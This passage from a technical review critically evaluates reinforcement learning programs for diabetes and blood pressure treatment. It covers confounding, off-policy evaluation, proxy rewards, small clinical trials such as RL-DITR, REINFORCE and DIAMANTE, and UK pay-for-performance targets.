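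All three use Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. It works through the records and moves each estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward that followed, plus the discounted value of the best action at the next visit. The Korean program needs only a table of 108 × 14 = 1,512 estimates. The other two have far too many possible states for a table, so neural networks produce the estimates.

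Taking the maximum causes errors when a treatment is rarely used. If doctors gave a drug to only a few patients in some state and those patients happened to do well, the drug's estimated value is too high, and taking the maximum selects that estimate. Sun and colleagues reduce this error by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it, and by penalising implausibly high estimates.

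The Korean records contained no HbA1c results. Oh and colleagues built their reward from quality-adjusted life years, converted into money, minus the cost of the drugs. They subtracted more quality of life for a systolic pressure of 160 mmHg or above (27.8%) than for heart or kidney disease (24.8%). High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so the reward depends on blood pressure more than one would expect of a reward based on quality of life. The 14 regimens include the combination of an ACE inhibitor and an angiotensin receptor blocker, which caused extra kidney problems in the ONTARGET trial.

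### How sicker patients distort the comparison

Doctors tend to give insulin to people whose diabetes is advanced, and those people have worse results whatever they take. In an invented example, insulin gives every patient a slightly better chance of getting HbA1c below 7%.

| Patients | Reached target on tablets | Reached target on insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with mild diabetes | 280 of 400 (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
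| 500 with advanced diabetes | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All 1,000 | 290 of 500 (58%) | 135 of 500 (27%) |

A program that can't tell the two kinds of patient apart will recommend tablets for everyone, which would lower the success rate in both groups. If its designers compare the visits where doctors happened to agree with it against the rest, they will find success rates of 58% and 27% and wrongly conclude that the program beats the doctors.

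Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. If the records show how advanced each patient's diabetes is, comparing patients at the same stage removes the error. If doctors relied on something they never wrote down, such as how ill a patient looked, no analysis of the records can fully remove it. Testing the program on patients left out of its training data doesn't help, because the same doctors chose their treatments in the same way.

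### Results borrowed from similar patients

When their program disagreed with the doctor, Zheng and colleagues used other patients' results to estimate what would have happened under the program's choice. Suppose the hypothetical 72-year-old woman's doctor added a sulfonylurea and the program would have chosen an SGLT-2 inhibitor. The method finds the roughly eight to ten most similar visits at which doctors did prescribe an SGLT-2 inhibitor and averages the outcomes.

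The researchers checked the method on treatments that patients had received, and its estimates correlated with the real results at 0.87 to 0.95. The method can therefore predict how people do on the drugs their doctors chose, but this check doesn't show how people on insulin would have done on metformin.

The estimated gains were small. At visits where the blood pressure program disagreed with doctors, estimated mean systolic blood pressure was 131.8 mmHg under the program and 132.4 mmHg under the doctors. At the rate Bidel and colleagues found in their pooled trials, this difference of 0.58 mmHg would prevent about 1% of major cardiovascular events. Averaged over all visits, including those where the program and doctors agreed, the difference was 0.1 mmHg. For glucose, estimated HbA1c was 7.80% under the program and 8.09% under the doctors at visits where they disagreed. Over all visits,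 it was 0.04 percentage points lower under the program.

Yet the paper's abstract reports that the share of these visits with SBP above 140 fell from 27% to 16%. Most of that fall is probably an artefact of averaging. Each estimate is the mean of ten patients' readings, which varies much less than individual readings do, so fewer estimates would land above 140 even if the treatment did nothing. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 15.7 mmHg for the real readings and 8.5 for the estimated ones. If both followed a bell curve, the narrower spread alone would cut the share above 140 from 31% to 19%, while lowering the mean by 0.58 mmHg with the spread unchanged would cut it only to 30%. The problem is even clearer for the combined system, where the share above 140 more than halved although mean SBP fell by only 0.18 mmHg.

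The individual disagreements also look like confounding. In the most common one, the glucose program recommended metformin where the doctor had prescribed insulin alone, and the estimated effect of this switch was an HbA1c 1.22 points lower. Some of these patients were probably on insulin because metformin had stopped working or because their kidneys could no longer clear it safely. The records included creatinine, which reflects kidney function, but Zheng and colleagues found that it influenced their combined program less than it did doctors, which they attribute to its absence from the reward.

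For blood pressure, the learned policy most often disagreed with clinicians by recommending a beta blocker in place of an ACE inhibitor, with an estimated benefit of 6.8 mmHg. This estimate is hard to believe because, in the LIFE trial, a beta blocker lowered systolic blood pressure slightly less than an angiotensin receptor blocker did, and patients taking the beta blocker had more strokes.

Zheng and colleagues' tables don't fully support their claim that the programs' benefits were consistent across subgroups. Among patients aged 60 or younger, estimated systolic blood pressure was 0.7 mmHg higher under the blood pressure program than under the doctors' treatment. The combined program raised the same age group's estimated cardiovascular risk by 2 percentage points.

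### Visits where the doctor agreed

Sun and colleagues compared visits at which the doctor's prescription matched the program's first choice with visits at which it didn't, so they didn't have to estimate the effects of untried treatments. HbA1c was below 7% three to six months after 61% of the matching visits and 22% of the others.

Patients at the matching visits already had a lower average HbA1c (6.94%, compared with 8.08% at the other visits) and had had diabetes for two years less. Splitting the visits by starting HbA1c shows how much this matters.

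| Starting HbA1c | Visits where the doctor agreed | Later below 7%, doctor agreed | Later below 7%, doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 91% | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| 7 to 9% | 16% | 27.2% | 21.4% |
| Above 9% | 19% | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| All | 44% | 61.3% | 21.5% |

Agreement mostly indicates that the patient's glucose was already under control. If the visits with disagreement had started with the same mix of HbA1c levels as the visits with agreement, about 56% would have ended with HbA1c below 7%, and the gap would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to 5.

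Sun and colleagues adjusted for many more recorded differences, including age, kidney function and past hypoglycaemia. This reduced the odds ratio for reaching the target when the doctor agreed with the program from 5.8 to 1.73. An unrecorded difference could explain the remaining association. Sun and colleagues point out that a doctor may repeat an old prescription because the patient doesn't want to change, and that the record won't show this. At a high HbA1c the program usually recommends more treatment, so such a visit counts as a disagreement. If the same patient also skips tablets, the poor result is attributed to the doctor's choice.

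Hospital admissions for hypoglycaemia were about equally common in the two groups after adjustment. This is mildly reassuring, because the program recommended more intensive treatment than doctors did for patients whose HbA1c was above 7%. However, medical records rarely include episodes that patients dealt with at home.

Oh and colleagues also found lower blood pressure among patients whose prescriptions matched the program's advice more often, but they describe no adjustment for differences between patients. In support of the program, they also argue that patients complied with its recommendations, because patients had a supply of the recommended drugs on 61 to 71% of days, but these patients were only following their own doctors. Their other argument is that the program agreed with doctors more often than an earlier model did, but this doesn't show that it would improve treatment, since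 a program that copied every prescription would agree completely.

### Complications and deaths

Sun and colleagues also report outcomes that matter directly to patients. For each person in the test data, they calculated the share of visits at which the doctor and the program agreed, then related it to complications and deaths over up to six years, adjusting for predicted risk at the start. More agreement was associated with fewer heart attacks and deaths, and less heart failure and kidney disease.

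The associations are too strong to be effects of treatment. In the regression, a patient whose doctors always agreed with all three programs had 91% lower odds of dying than a patient whose doctors never did. Few patients are at either extreme, but even 20 percentage points more agreement on each program corresponds to 38% lower odds. No randomised comparison of glucose or blood pressure targets has found a reduction close to 91%. Deaths fell by 27% in SPRINT, the most favourable trial, and rose in ACCORD's glucose trial.

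A simpler explanation is that agreement tracks good health. Agreement on glucose treatment is much more common when HbA1c is below 7%, so a patient with years of agreement has usually had years of well-controlled glucose, for whatever reason. Full agreement on blood pressure treatment was associated with 72% lower odds of kidney disease, but early kidney damage could itself cause some of the disagreement, because it raises blood pressure and limits which drugs a doctor can use. Adjusting for patients' initial risk can't remove the effect of later changes in their health.

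Sun and colleagues say that their design doesn't allow a causal conclusion. Oh and colleagues are less careful, and conclude that their model improves treatment because complications tended to fall as agreement rose. Neither result is good evidence that the programs would prevent complications or deaths. Zheng and colleagues report only a predicted cardiovascular risk, not complications or deaths.

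### The sepsis dispute

Researchers had already argued over these problems in intensive care. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. It sorted patients into 750 states and selected one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The team reported that its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' and that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

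The second finding has the same weakness as the Singapore comparison. Doctors give small doses to mildly ill patients, who mostly survive, so deaths would also be rare among patients whose treatment matched the advice of a program that always recommended very small doses.

The first finding came from importance sampling, which reweights the records so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced. Each patient's weight is

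w = product over all decisions of π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the probability that the new policy chooses the recorded action and b is the probability that doctors do. If doctors give a drug at one visit in five and the new policy always gives it, each patient who received it stands in for five. A patient whose doctor departs even once from what the new policy allows gets a weight of zero.

With many decisions in a row, almost everyone drops out. Suppose a program always recommends one treatment, and doctors agree with it at 43% of visits, as in Singapore, independently each time. Only about one patient in 19 million would match it through twenty quarterly visits. At New York's 86%, one in twenty would. In practice agreement tends to persist from visit to visit, which helps somewhat, but the few remaining patients can have enormous weights. The effective sample size measures the damage:

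(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If one patient in a hundred has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, the hundred patients provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues re-examined the AI Clinician in 2019, including its advice for individual patients. According to Singh and colleagues, their criticism was that the policy was sensitive to how the designers had divided patients into states, and that its apparent advantage over doctors came partly from the evaluation method. In the same year, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, advised readers to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors, how much of the data is relevant to the new policy, and whether that policy would behave as intended with future patients.

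Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who helped create the AI Clinician, also helped write those guidelines, so the two sides agreed on a good deal. The creators had chosen their policy by a cautious lower estimate of its value and tested it on records from other hospitals. They also published a longer account of their methods in 2019. Testing on other hospitals' records guards against the quirks of one hospital, but not against habits that doctors share, such as giving the sickest patients the highest doses. In 2022 members of the group tested the program on four kinds of dangerous decision and found that it made fewer than doctors did of three kinds and about as many of the fourth. This partly answers the worry about individual recommendations, but does not show whether more patients would survive.

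Two later papers add practical warnings. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of a standard procedure leads researchers to use methods that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examines what happens when researchers group events into blocks of time, as the AI Clinician's creators did. If a patient's glucose drops at two o'clock and the doctor cuts the insulin at three, a four-hour block puts both events together, and the cut can look like the cause of the drop. Averaging glucose within a block can also hide the low reading.

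### Scoring on the rewarded biomarker

Most of these programs are judged by the measurement they were trained to improve. Zheng and colleagues reward falls in HbA1c, systolic blood pressure and predicted risk, then report the same three measures. Sun and colleagues reward an HbA1c below 7% and count how many patients reach that target. Even a perfect off-policy evaluation of this kind would show only that the program lowers the number. A drug like rosiglitazone, which lowers HbA1c but has been linked to heart attacks, would pass the same test.

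More recent work still uses lab values to judge treatment decisions. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the sensible idea that a program shouldn't copy doctors' mistakes. Using records of 1,601 patients from a Singapore hospital, the researchers label a decision as bad if both HbA1c and fasting glucose are higher at the next visit. The program learns one policy that avoids the bad decisions and another that imitates them, then blends the two into a third. It infers a reward that ranks the avoiding policy first, the blend second and the imitating policy last, and learns a final policy from that reward.

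The label is crude for diabetes, which tends to worsen over the years even with good treatment. For sepsis, the same researchers also tried a fairer label, which marks a decision as bad only if the patient did worse than the average for similar patients. They kept the simpler label for diabetes so they could compare their program with earlier ones.

Perera and colleagues estimate that 58.2% of patients would end treatment with an HbA1c of 7% or more under the final policy, compared with 73.6% under the doctors. HbA1c therefore defines both what counts as a mistake and what counts as success. The 21 patient features don't include hypoglycaemia, the most obvious harm of lowering HbA1c further, so the program has no direct information about it. The effective sample size was 302 decisions out of 5,452. A simple survey of 302 people would have a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points on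 a figure like 58.2%, yet they report a margin of 0.01.

*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2025) applies the approach to diet, exercise, smoking and drinking. The data come from an American health survey of 119,555 participants, each surveyed only once. Tang groups people with similar backgrounds into artificial "individuals", which yields 3,551 examples. A neural network predicts glucose from a person's condition and habits. The program then makes a single decision, choosing the habits with the best predicted score, so it doesn't plan ahead.

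A one-time survey can't show whether a habit changed anyone's glucose. People often cut down on sugar after a diabetes diagnosis, so the network could easily learn that eating less sugar goes with high glucose. The program also treats depression and sleep disorders as "habits" it can set, although a doctor can't prescribe whether someone has them.

The reward is the negative of Magni's risk index, and the printed formula has a serious unit error. Its constants are meant for glucose in mg/dL, where the best score comes at about 139, but Tang gives the unit as mmol/L. With glucose in mmol/L, the penalty is about 598 at 5, a normal fasting level, and about 252 at 15, a level typical of badly controlled diabetes. A program that followed this formula would prescribe whatever raised glucose. The error may be in the paper but not in the program. The published results can't settle this, because they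 show the reward rising and levelling off during training, and would look much the same either way. The abstract mentions a check against prescriptions from three doctors, but the paper reports no results from it.

For hypertension, Chen and Marrero train on simulated patients instead, which avoids confounding by doctors' choices but relies on the simulator being accurate. Their survey of earlier work describes Zheng and colleagues' system as "substantially reducing cardiovascular risk outcomes". The reduction was in an estimate of predicted risk, and no patient's treatment changed.

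### Severity hidden in the reward

Replacing the biomarker with a real outcome doesn't solve the evaluation problem. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained programs to choose drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. The main reward was based on each patient's disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

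When the reward also penalized getting worse in the first three days, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 units of reward (p = 0.0002), or about 0.06 points on the disability scale. A standard check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain this result. Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and early deterioration from their condition on arrival, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted values. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). It disappeared when the outcome was disability after one year.

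In an exact calculation, this correction should not change the program's advantage over the doctors, because a prediction based only on the patient's condition on arrival lowers both scores by the same amount, much as potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The advantage probably shrank because the evaluation had counted the effect of milder illness as a benefit of treatment. The network may have adjusted for severity imperfectly, or the state may have lacked some information about severity, since it had 421 features and the prediction used 743. The corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the correction. Rhee estimates that the correction could also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but even allowing for that, the benefit would be very small.

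In the same study, the policy's estimated value depended heavily on the evaluation method. Values taken directly from the Q estimates were 5 to 131 times higher than those from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to estimate the value of a fixed policy without always taking the highest estimate. Importance sampling was unusable because its effective sample size was about two patients per thousand.

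Rewards built from HbA1c and SBP can also reflect how ill a patient was before treatment. Sun and colleagues' program earns a point when the next HbA1c is below 7%, which a patient who starts at 6.5% will often achieve on any treatment. Zheng and colleagues reward the change since the last visit, which removes the starting level but can cause the opposite error. If a man's SBP averages 140 mmHg and he reads 150 one morning, his next reading will on average be 10 mmHg lower even if the drug his doctor adds does nothing. A program that compared only patients with the same starting reading would avoid both errors. A neural network that learns from many kinds of patient at once may not. It will then tend to undervalue extra drugs if it is rewarded for low readings, and overvalue them if it is rewarded for drops in readings.

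## Learned systems tested on patients

Researchers have tested a few reinforcement learning systems for diabetes on patients. Some adjust insulin doses, and others choose which text messages a patient receives. None of the trials below let a system choose among classes of diabetes drug or change blood pressure treatment, as the systems from Sun and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues would.

### How RL-DITR works

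*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The researchers trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai and divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime.

The system has two parts. A patient model takes the patient's history and a proposed dose, then predicts the next glucose reading and whether it will fall between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. A policy model is trained on the patient model, so it can safely try doses that no doctor gave. The patient model's glucose predictions were wrong by 2.1 mmol/L on average. This error matters most near the bottom of the range, where a patient with a predicted reading of 5.5 could easily be at 3.4.

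The reward is highest in the middle of that range. Wang and colleagues name it after Magni, but its constants come from Kovatchev's index. The printed formula has a misplaced bracket and would give −1 at every glucose level. This must be a misprint, because they report a correlation of 0.80 between total reward and time in range. With the bracket corrected, a reading of 3.9 mmol/L or above earns

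r = 1 − min(15.5, Kovatchev's index) / 7.75

and any lower reading earns −1. The reward peaks at 1 when glucose is about 6.2 mmol/L, falls to zero at 3.9 and 10.0, and reaches −1 at about 12.1.

This reward allows a fair amount of risk. A steady reading of 8.0 mmol/L earns 0.73. If a larger dose would bring the reading to 6.2 but might push it below 3.9 instead, a program that maximized the reward for that reading alone would give the dose whenever the chance of a low was under about 13%. The reward penalizes a reading of 2.0 no more than one of 3.8. The discount factor is 0.9 per period, so a reading five days ahead counts for less than 3% of its full weight.

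### Imitating doctors

RL-DITR's training combines three goals: favouring recorded doses that were followed by high rewards, favouring doses that did well on the patient model, and staying close to the doctor's dose. The project's code page, GitHub's *RL-DITR*, says the imitation is meant to "guarantee the safe states". It can't guarantee that, because it only penalises departures from the doctor's dose during training. It also copies the doctors' mistakes along with their good judgement.

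The trained program's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units in one set of test records and 1.20 in another. Wang and colleagues present this as superior "insulin titration optimization", but, as with Oh and colleagues' program, close agreement with doctors is not evidence of better treatment.

They also compared the program with 15 doctors on 226 doses for 40 past patients, using the doses chosen by three specialists as the standard.

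| | Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Doctors with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 |

In a blinded comparison on cases from another hospital, specialists preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time. This is better evidence than agreement with past prescriptions, because the specialists could have preferred the doctor's plan. But they were judging the probable effects of the program's doses, which no patient received.

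### Sixteen patients for five days

In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested RL-DITR on 16 inpatients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, whose HbA1c averaged 8.8%. For up to five days the program recommended insulin doses, and doctors, who could reject any recommendation, accepted 90.2% of them. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L stayed at just over 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

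The trial shows that the program can work in a hospital ward and that doctors there will use it. But there was no control group, so the trial can't show that the program lowered glucose more than the doctors would have done. The patients ate standard meals and would have had their insulin adjusted anyway. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors' adjustments would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11, the same reduction the program achieved.

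The trial is too small to establish safety. Even if severe hypoglycaemia affected 17% of such patients, there would be a 5% chance of no cases in a group of 16. Five days is also too short to measure much effect on HbA1c.

### Larger trials of other programs

The same hospital department also led a randomised trial of a different program, iNCDSS. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which predicts insulin doses with a large set of decision trees fitted to the records of 3,275 patients. It uses supervised learning, with no reward to maximise. In 23 inpatients treated for a week, mean glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, and doctors accepted 97.8% of the doses.

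Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, then randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior doctors for five days. Time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better with the program, which ruled out the 6-point disadvantage the investigators had set as their limit. No patient in either group had a severe hypoglycaemic episode.

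These results make it hard to attribute the lower glucose in RL-DITR's patients to its reward. A program without a reward lowered glucose at least as much in similar patients at the same hospital, though over a period two days longer, and the two systems were not compared in a randomised trial.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026. They found seven, including the one by Ying and colleagues, and described none of the programs as reinforcement learning. One trial tested a voice assistant that applied fixed dosing rules approved by clinicians. After eight weeks, 81% of its users had reached their glucose goal, compared with 25% of patients under standard care. The assistant changed doses 7.3 times on average, compared with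 1.6 times under standard care. Frequent dose changes may therefore matter more than how a program learned to make them.

A second trial of reinforcement learning for insulin involved people with type 1 diabetes. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that learns how much each person should adjust a mealtime dose for fatty food or exercise. According to the registration on Syfrah, the program updated the dosing settings weekly for about four months. This trial had no control group either.

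### REINFORCE: rewarded for opened pill bottles

In REINFORCE, a trial at a Boston hospital, a program chose text messages to encourage people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients with an HbA1c of at least 7.5% to receive daily messages or none (*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, 2024). All the patients received pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded each opening. The program's reward, from 0 to 1, was the share of the day's doses for which the patient opened the bottle.

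The program was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that picks the best action for the current situation without planning ahead. Each day it chose whether a message should, for example, mention the patient's family, report how many days they had taken their tablets that week, or warn of the consequences of missing doses. It then drew a matching message at random from 128 that the researchers had written.

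Over six months, adherence averaged 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups roughly doubled the gap to 13.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The result depends on that adjustment, because the unadjusted interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from roughly 9 points worse to 22 points better. Adherence varied more than twice as much between patients as the investigators had expected, so 60 people were too few for a precise estimate.

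The trial also can't show whether learning helped, because the control group got no messages to encourage adherence, and any daily reminder might have worked as well. The trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Reinforcement Learning in Diabetes Mellitus Trial (REINFORCE)*, describes a control group that would receive untailored messages, which would have shown whether learning made a difference. *Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging* (Epistemonikos, 2023) lists a follow-up trial with that design in community health centres.

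Adherence is not always good for the patient. Suppose the hypothetical 72-year-old woman, who could have joined this trial, felt shaky one morning, couldn't face breakfast and sensibly skipped her sulfonylurea. The program would score zero for that dose. If a message about the dangers of missed tablets persuaded her to take it, the program would score a full point and she might have a hypoglycaemic episode. The program sent many such warnings early in the trial, then moved towards more positive messages. It did so in response to how often people opened their bottles, because the reward did not include how the messages made them feel.

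### DIAMANTE: rewarded for steps

Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar program, whose reward was based on daily steps, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Unlike REINFORCE, this trial, called DIAMANTE, compared a group whose messages the program chose with a group whose messages were chosen at random. A control group received only a weekly question about mood. The analysis covered 168 people over 24 weeks.

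| Group | Estimated daily steps at the start | Gain over 24 weeks | Estimated daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages chosen by the program | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Messages chosen at random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the learning program worked, because its group's steps rose significantly faster than the others'. But the three groups finished almost level, as shown in the last column, which adds their estimates together. The program's group started lowest, so some of its gain may have been a return to normal activity after a slow start. The statistical model also assumed that everyone in a group shared the same trend, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Among the 105 people recruited online, the difference in trends was not significant.

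The program's group also received more messages, since the program sent no motivational message on only 9% of occasions, compared with 24% for the random method. Some of the program's advantage may come from learning that a message works better than silence, a rule the researchers could have written themselves. The reward did not penalize interrupting people.

Participants' own phones counted their steps, and the investigators gave no instructions about carrying the phones. A message such as "Yesterday, you walked 3824 steps" could prompt someone to walk more, or just to carry the phone on walks they already took, and both would raise the reward equally. The benefit may also fade. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a trial protocol, notes that in two earlier six-week studies, messages increased people's steps at first but the effect later weakened.

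### From a message to a complication avoided

Each of these rewards is several steps away from patient welfare. The table shows which steps the trials measured.

| Step | RL-DITR | REINFORCE | DIAMANTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | Glucose readings: measured | Bottle openings: measured | Steps on the phone: measured |
| Patient's behaviour | Not part of the reward | Swallowing the tablet: assumed, with support from earlier studies | Walking more: assumed |
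| Lower HbA1c | Trial too short | Planned as an outcome, but not in the published results | Not reported |
| Fewer complications | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

Lauffenburger and colleagues describe an earlier trial that measured HbA1c in 27 people with type 2 diabetes. Messages chosen by reinforcement learning led to more physical activity and lower HbA1c than a standard weekly message. This supports the link from activity to HbA1c, but in very few people. *A randomized controlled trial of an app-based intervention on physical activity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested motivational messages without a learning program and tracked both steps and glucose control, so measuring both is practical.

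A chain of stand-ins can fail even if every link holds fairly well. If bottle openings have a correlation of 0.7 with HbA1c reduction, and HbA1c reduction has a correlation of 0.7 with better health, the correlation between bottle openings and better health can still be as low as

0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02

A gain in adherence may also lead to a smaller gain in health. Suppose a tablet lowers HbA1c by one point when a patient takes every dose, and by proportionally less when they miss some. REINFORCE's adjusted gain of 13.6 percentage points in adherence would then lower HbA1c by about 0.14 points. At the rate found in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, that corresponds to about 6% fewer microvascular complications, if patients kept up the better adherence for years.

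None of the three trials reported complications, quality of life or death as an outcome. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, a later analysis of DIAMANTE, examined how well patients and their clinicians communicated, which is closer to what patients care about than a step count. The trials could not have detected a reduction in complications, because patients spent only about 40 years in total under the three programs, nearly all of it receiving messages. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, it took 360 patient-years of intensive treatment to prevent one microvascular complication.

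### What kept patients safe

RL-DITR had several safeguards besides its reward. It was trained to keep its doses close to those doctors chose, and doctors reviewed every recommendation. Staff measured glucose seven times a day, and the trial excluded people with ketoacidosis or planned surgery. The program could recommend at most 40 units at a time, but that limit offered little protection, since the median patient treated with iNCDSS in Ying and colleagues' trial took 27 units in a whole day.

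Safety limits can do more when they fit the patient. Rodrigues and colleagues describe PEPPER, a program that advises people with type 1 diabetes on mealtime insulin. Its safety limits restricted about 5% of its recommendations for a typical user. PEPPER neither increased hypoglycaemia nor significantly improved time in range.

Imitation can keep a program about as safe as what it copies, but it also limits how much better the program can be. In another of the seven trials, researchers trained a neural network to copy an established insulin pump controller. Time in range was 86% with the copy and 87% with the original. Programs that imitate doctors copy them less exactly, and small differences in dose can add up over time, as they did in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations. There is much less time for this to happen in five days with frequent glucose checks than in months of treatment at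 home.

Doctors rejected about one in ten of RL-DITR's recommendations, so the trial tested the program and the doctors together, and the effects the rejected doses would have had are unknown. Doctors accepted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations, which could mean that the advice was good or that they had stopped checking it closely. Before the 16-patient trial, Wang and colleagues asked endocrinologists to review 40 of RL-DITR's plans twice, at least two weeks apart. The doctors adopted more of the plans the second time, after working with the system. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but greater trust also makes doctors' approval a weaker safeguard.

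The main safeguard in the text-messaging programs was that they could send only messages researchers had written in advance. The worst they could do directly was send an unhelpful or upsetting one. A program that prescribes drugs can do far more harm with the same kind of reward.

The absence of severe hypoglycaemia in the RL-DITR trial is therefore better evidence for the safeguards than for the reward, though it is weak evidence for both. To test the reward separately, researchers could randomly assign patients to a program that only imitates doctors or to one that also maximises the reward, with the same doctors reviewing both. If the two did equally well, the reward would add nothing. If the second produced lower glucose, researchers would still need to follow patients for years to find out whether they were healthier.

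## Observational studies of target payments and of a cost-based risk score

Doctors have worked for two decades under rewards based on HbA1c and blood pressure, while no learning program has spent years choosing drugs for such a reward. Since 2004 the UK has paid general practices partly according to how many of their patients have readings below a threshold. American bodies have graded health plans on similar measures, and Medicare began a payment programme in 2026. The records of the older schemes cover millions of patients over many years, far more than any trial of a learning system.

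### The UK framework

Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, practices earn points for meeting targets, which the NHS converts into money. At first these payments made up about a quarter of a practice's income. *Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Management and Pay-for-Performance in the UK* lists 99 points for diabetes in the original scheme, about half of which depended on readings. A blood pressure of 145/85 mmHg or less was worth up to 17 points, an HbA1c of 7.4% or less up to 16, and an HbA1c of 10% or less up to another 11. The looser HbA1c threshold was an intermediate target, so a practice could earn points for lowering a patient's HbA1c from 11% to 9.5%.

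The thresholds have moved several times.

| From | Lowest HbA1c threshold | Blood pressure threshold for people with hypertension (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.4% | 150/90 |
| 2009 | 7% | 150/90 |
| 2011 | 7.5% | 150/90 |
| 2013 | 7.5% | 140/90 under age 80, for one year |
| 2019 | 7.5%, or 9% for frail people | 140/90 under age 80, 150/90 from 80 |
| 2026 | 7.5%, or 9% for frail people | As before, but leaving out frail people |

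The current rules are in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026). Blood pressure targets now carry 140 of the 582 points and HbA1c targets 27, which fits the trial evidence that blood pressure is the better guide to benefit. For each target, a practice earns

points = points available × (share of patients at target − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A practice can earn up to 17 points for keeping patients' HbA1c at 7.5% or less. Points rise from zero when 35% of patients meet this target to the maximum at 75%, so a practice with 60% at target earns 10.6 points. A practice can therefore leave a quarter of its patients above the threshold without losing points. Only the last reading in the year to 31 March counts.

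NHS England warns that universal HbA1c targets may lead to overtreatment, and its 9% limit for frail people is meant only to prevent symptoms. But neither HbA1c target has a lower limit, so an overtreated patient with a very low reading still counts as a success.

### Where to set the threshold

The 7% target was controversial from the start. Straight Statistics' *How the overtreatment of diabetics may have cost lives* notes that officials agreed the target in October 2008, after the ACCORD and ADVANCE trials had reported. Lehman and Krumholz (2009), in *Tight control of blood glucose in long standing type 2 diabetes*, argued that the evidence did not support going below 7% and that doing so might harm patients. Griffin and Graffy (2009) defended the target in *New QOF glycaemia targets are achievable and evidence based*. An online response, *New QOF glycaemia targets are achievable and based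 on a balanced review*, complained that the critics had ignored recent British, American and European guidelines.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. People newly diagnosed with diabetes resemble the patients in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, whose intensive group reached an HbA1c of 7.0% and eventually benefited. People who have had diabetes for ten years and also have heart disease are more like ACCORD's patients. Under a single threshold, doctors earned the same payment for getting either kind of patient to the target.

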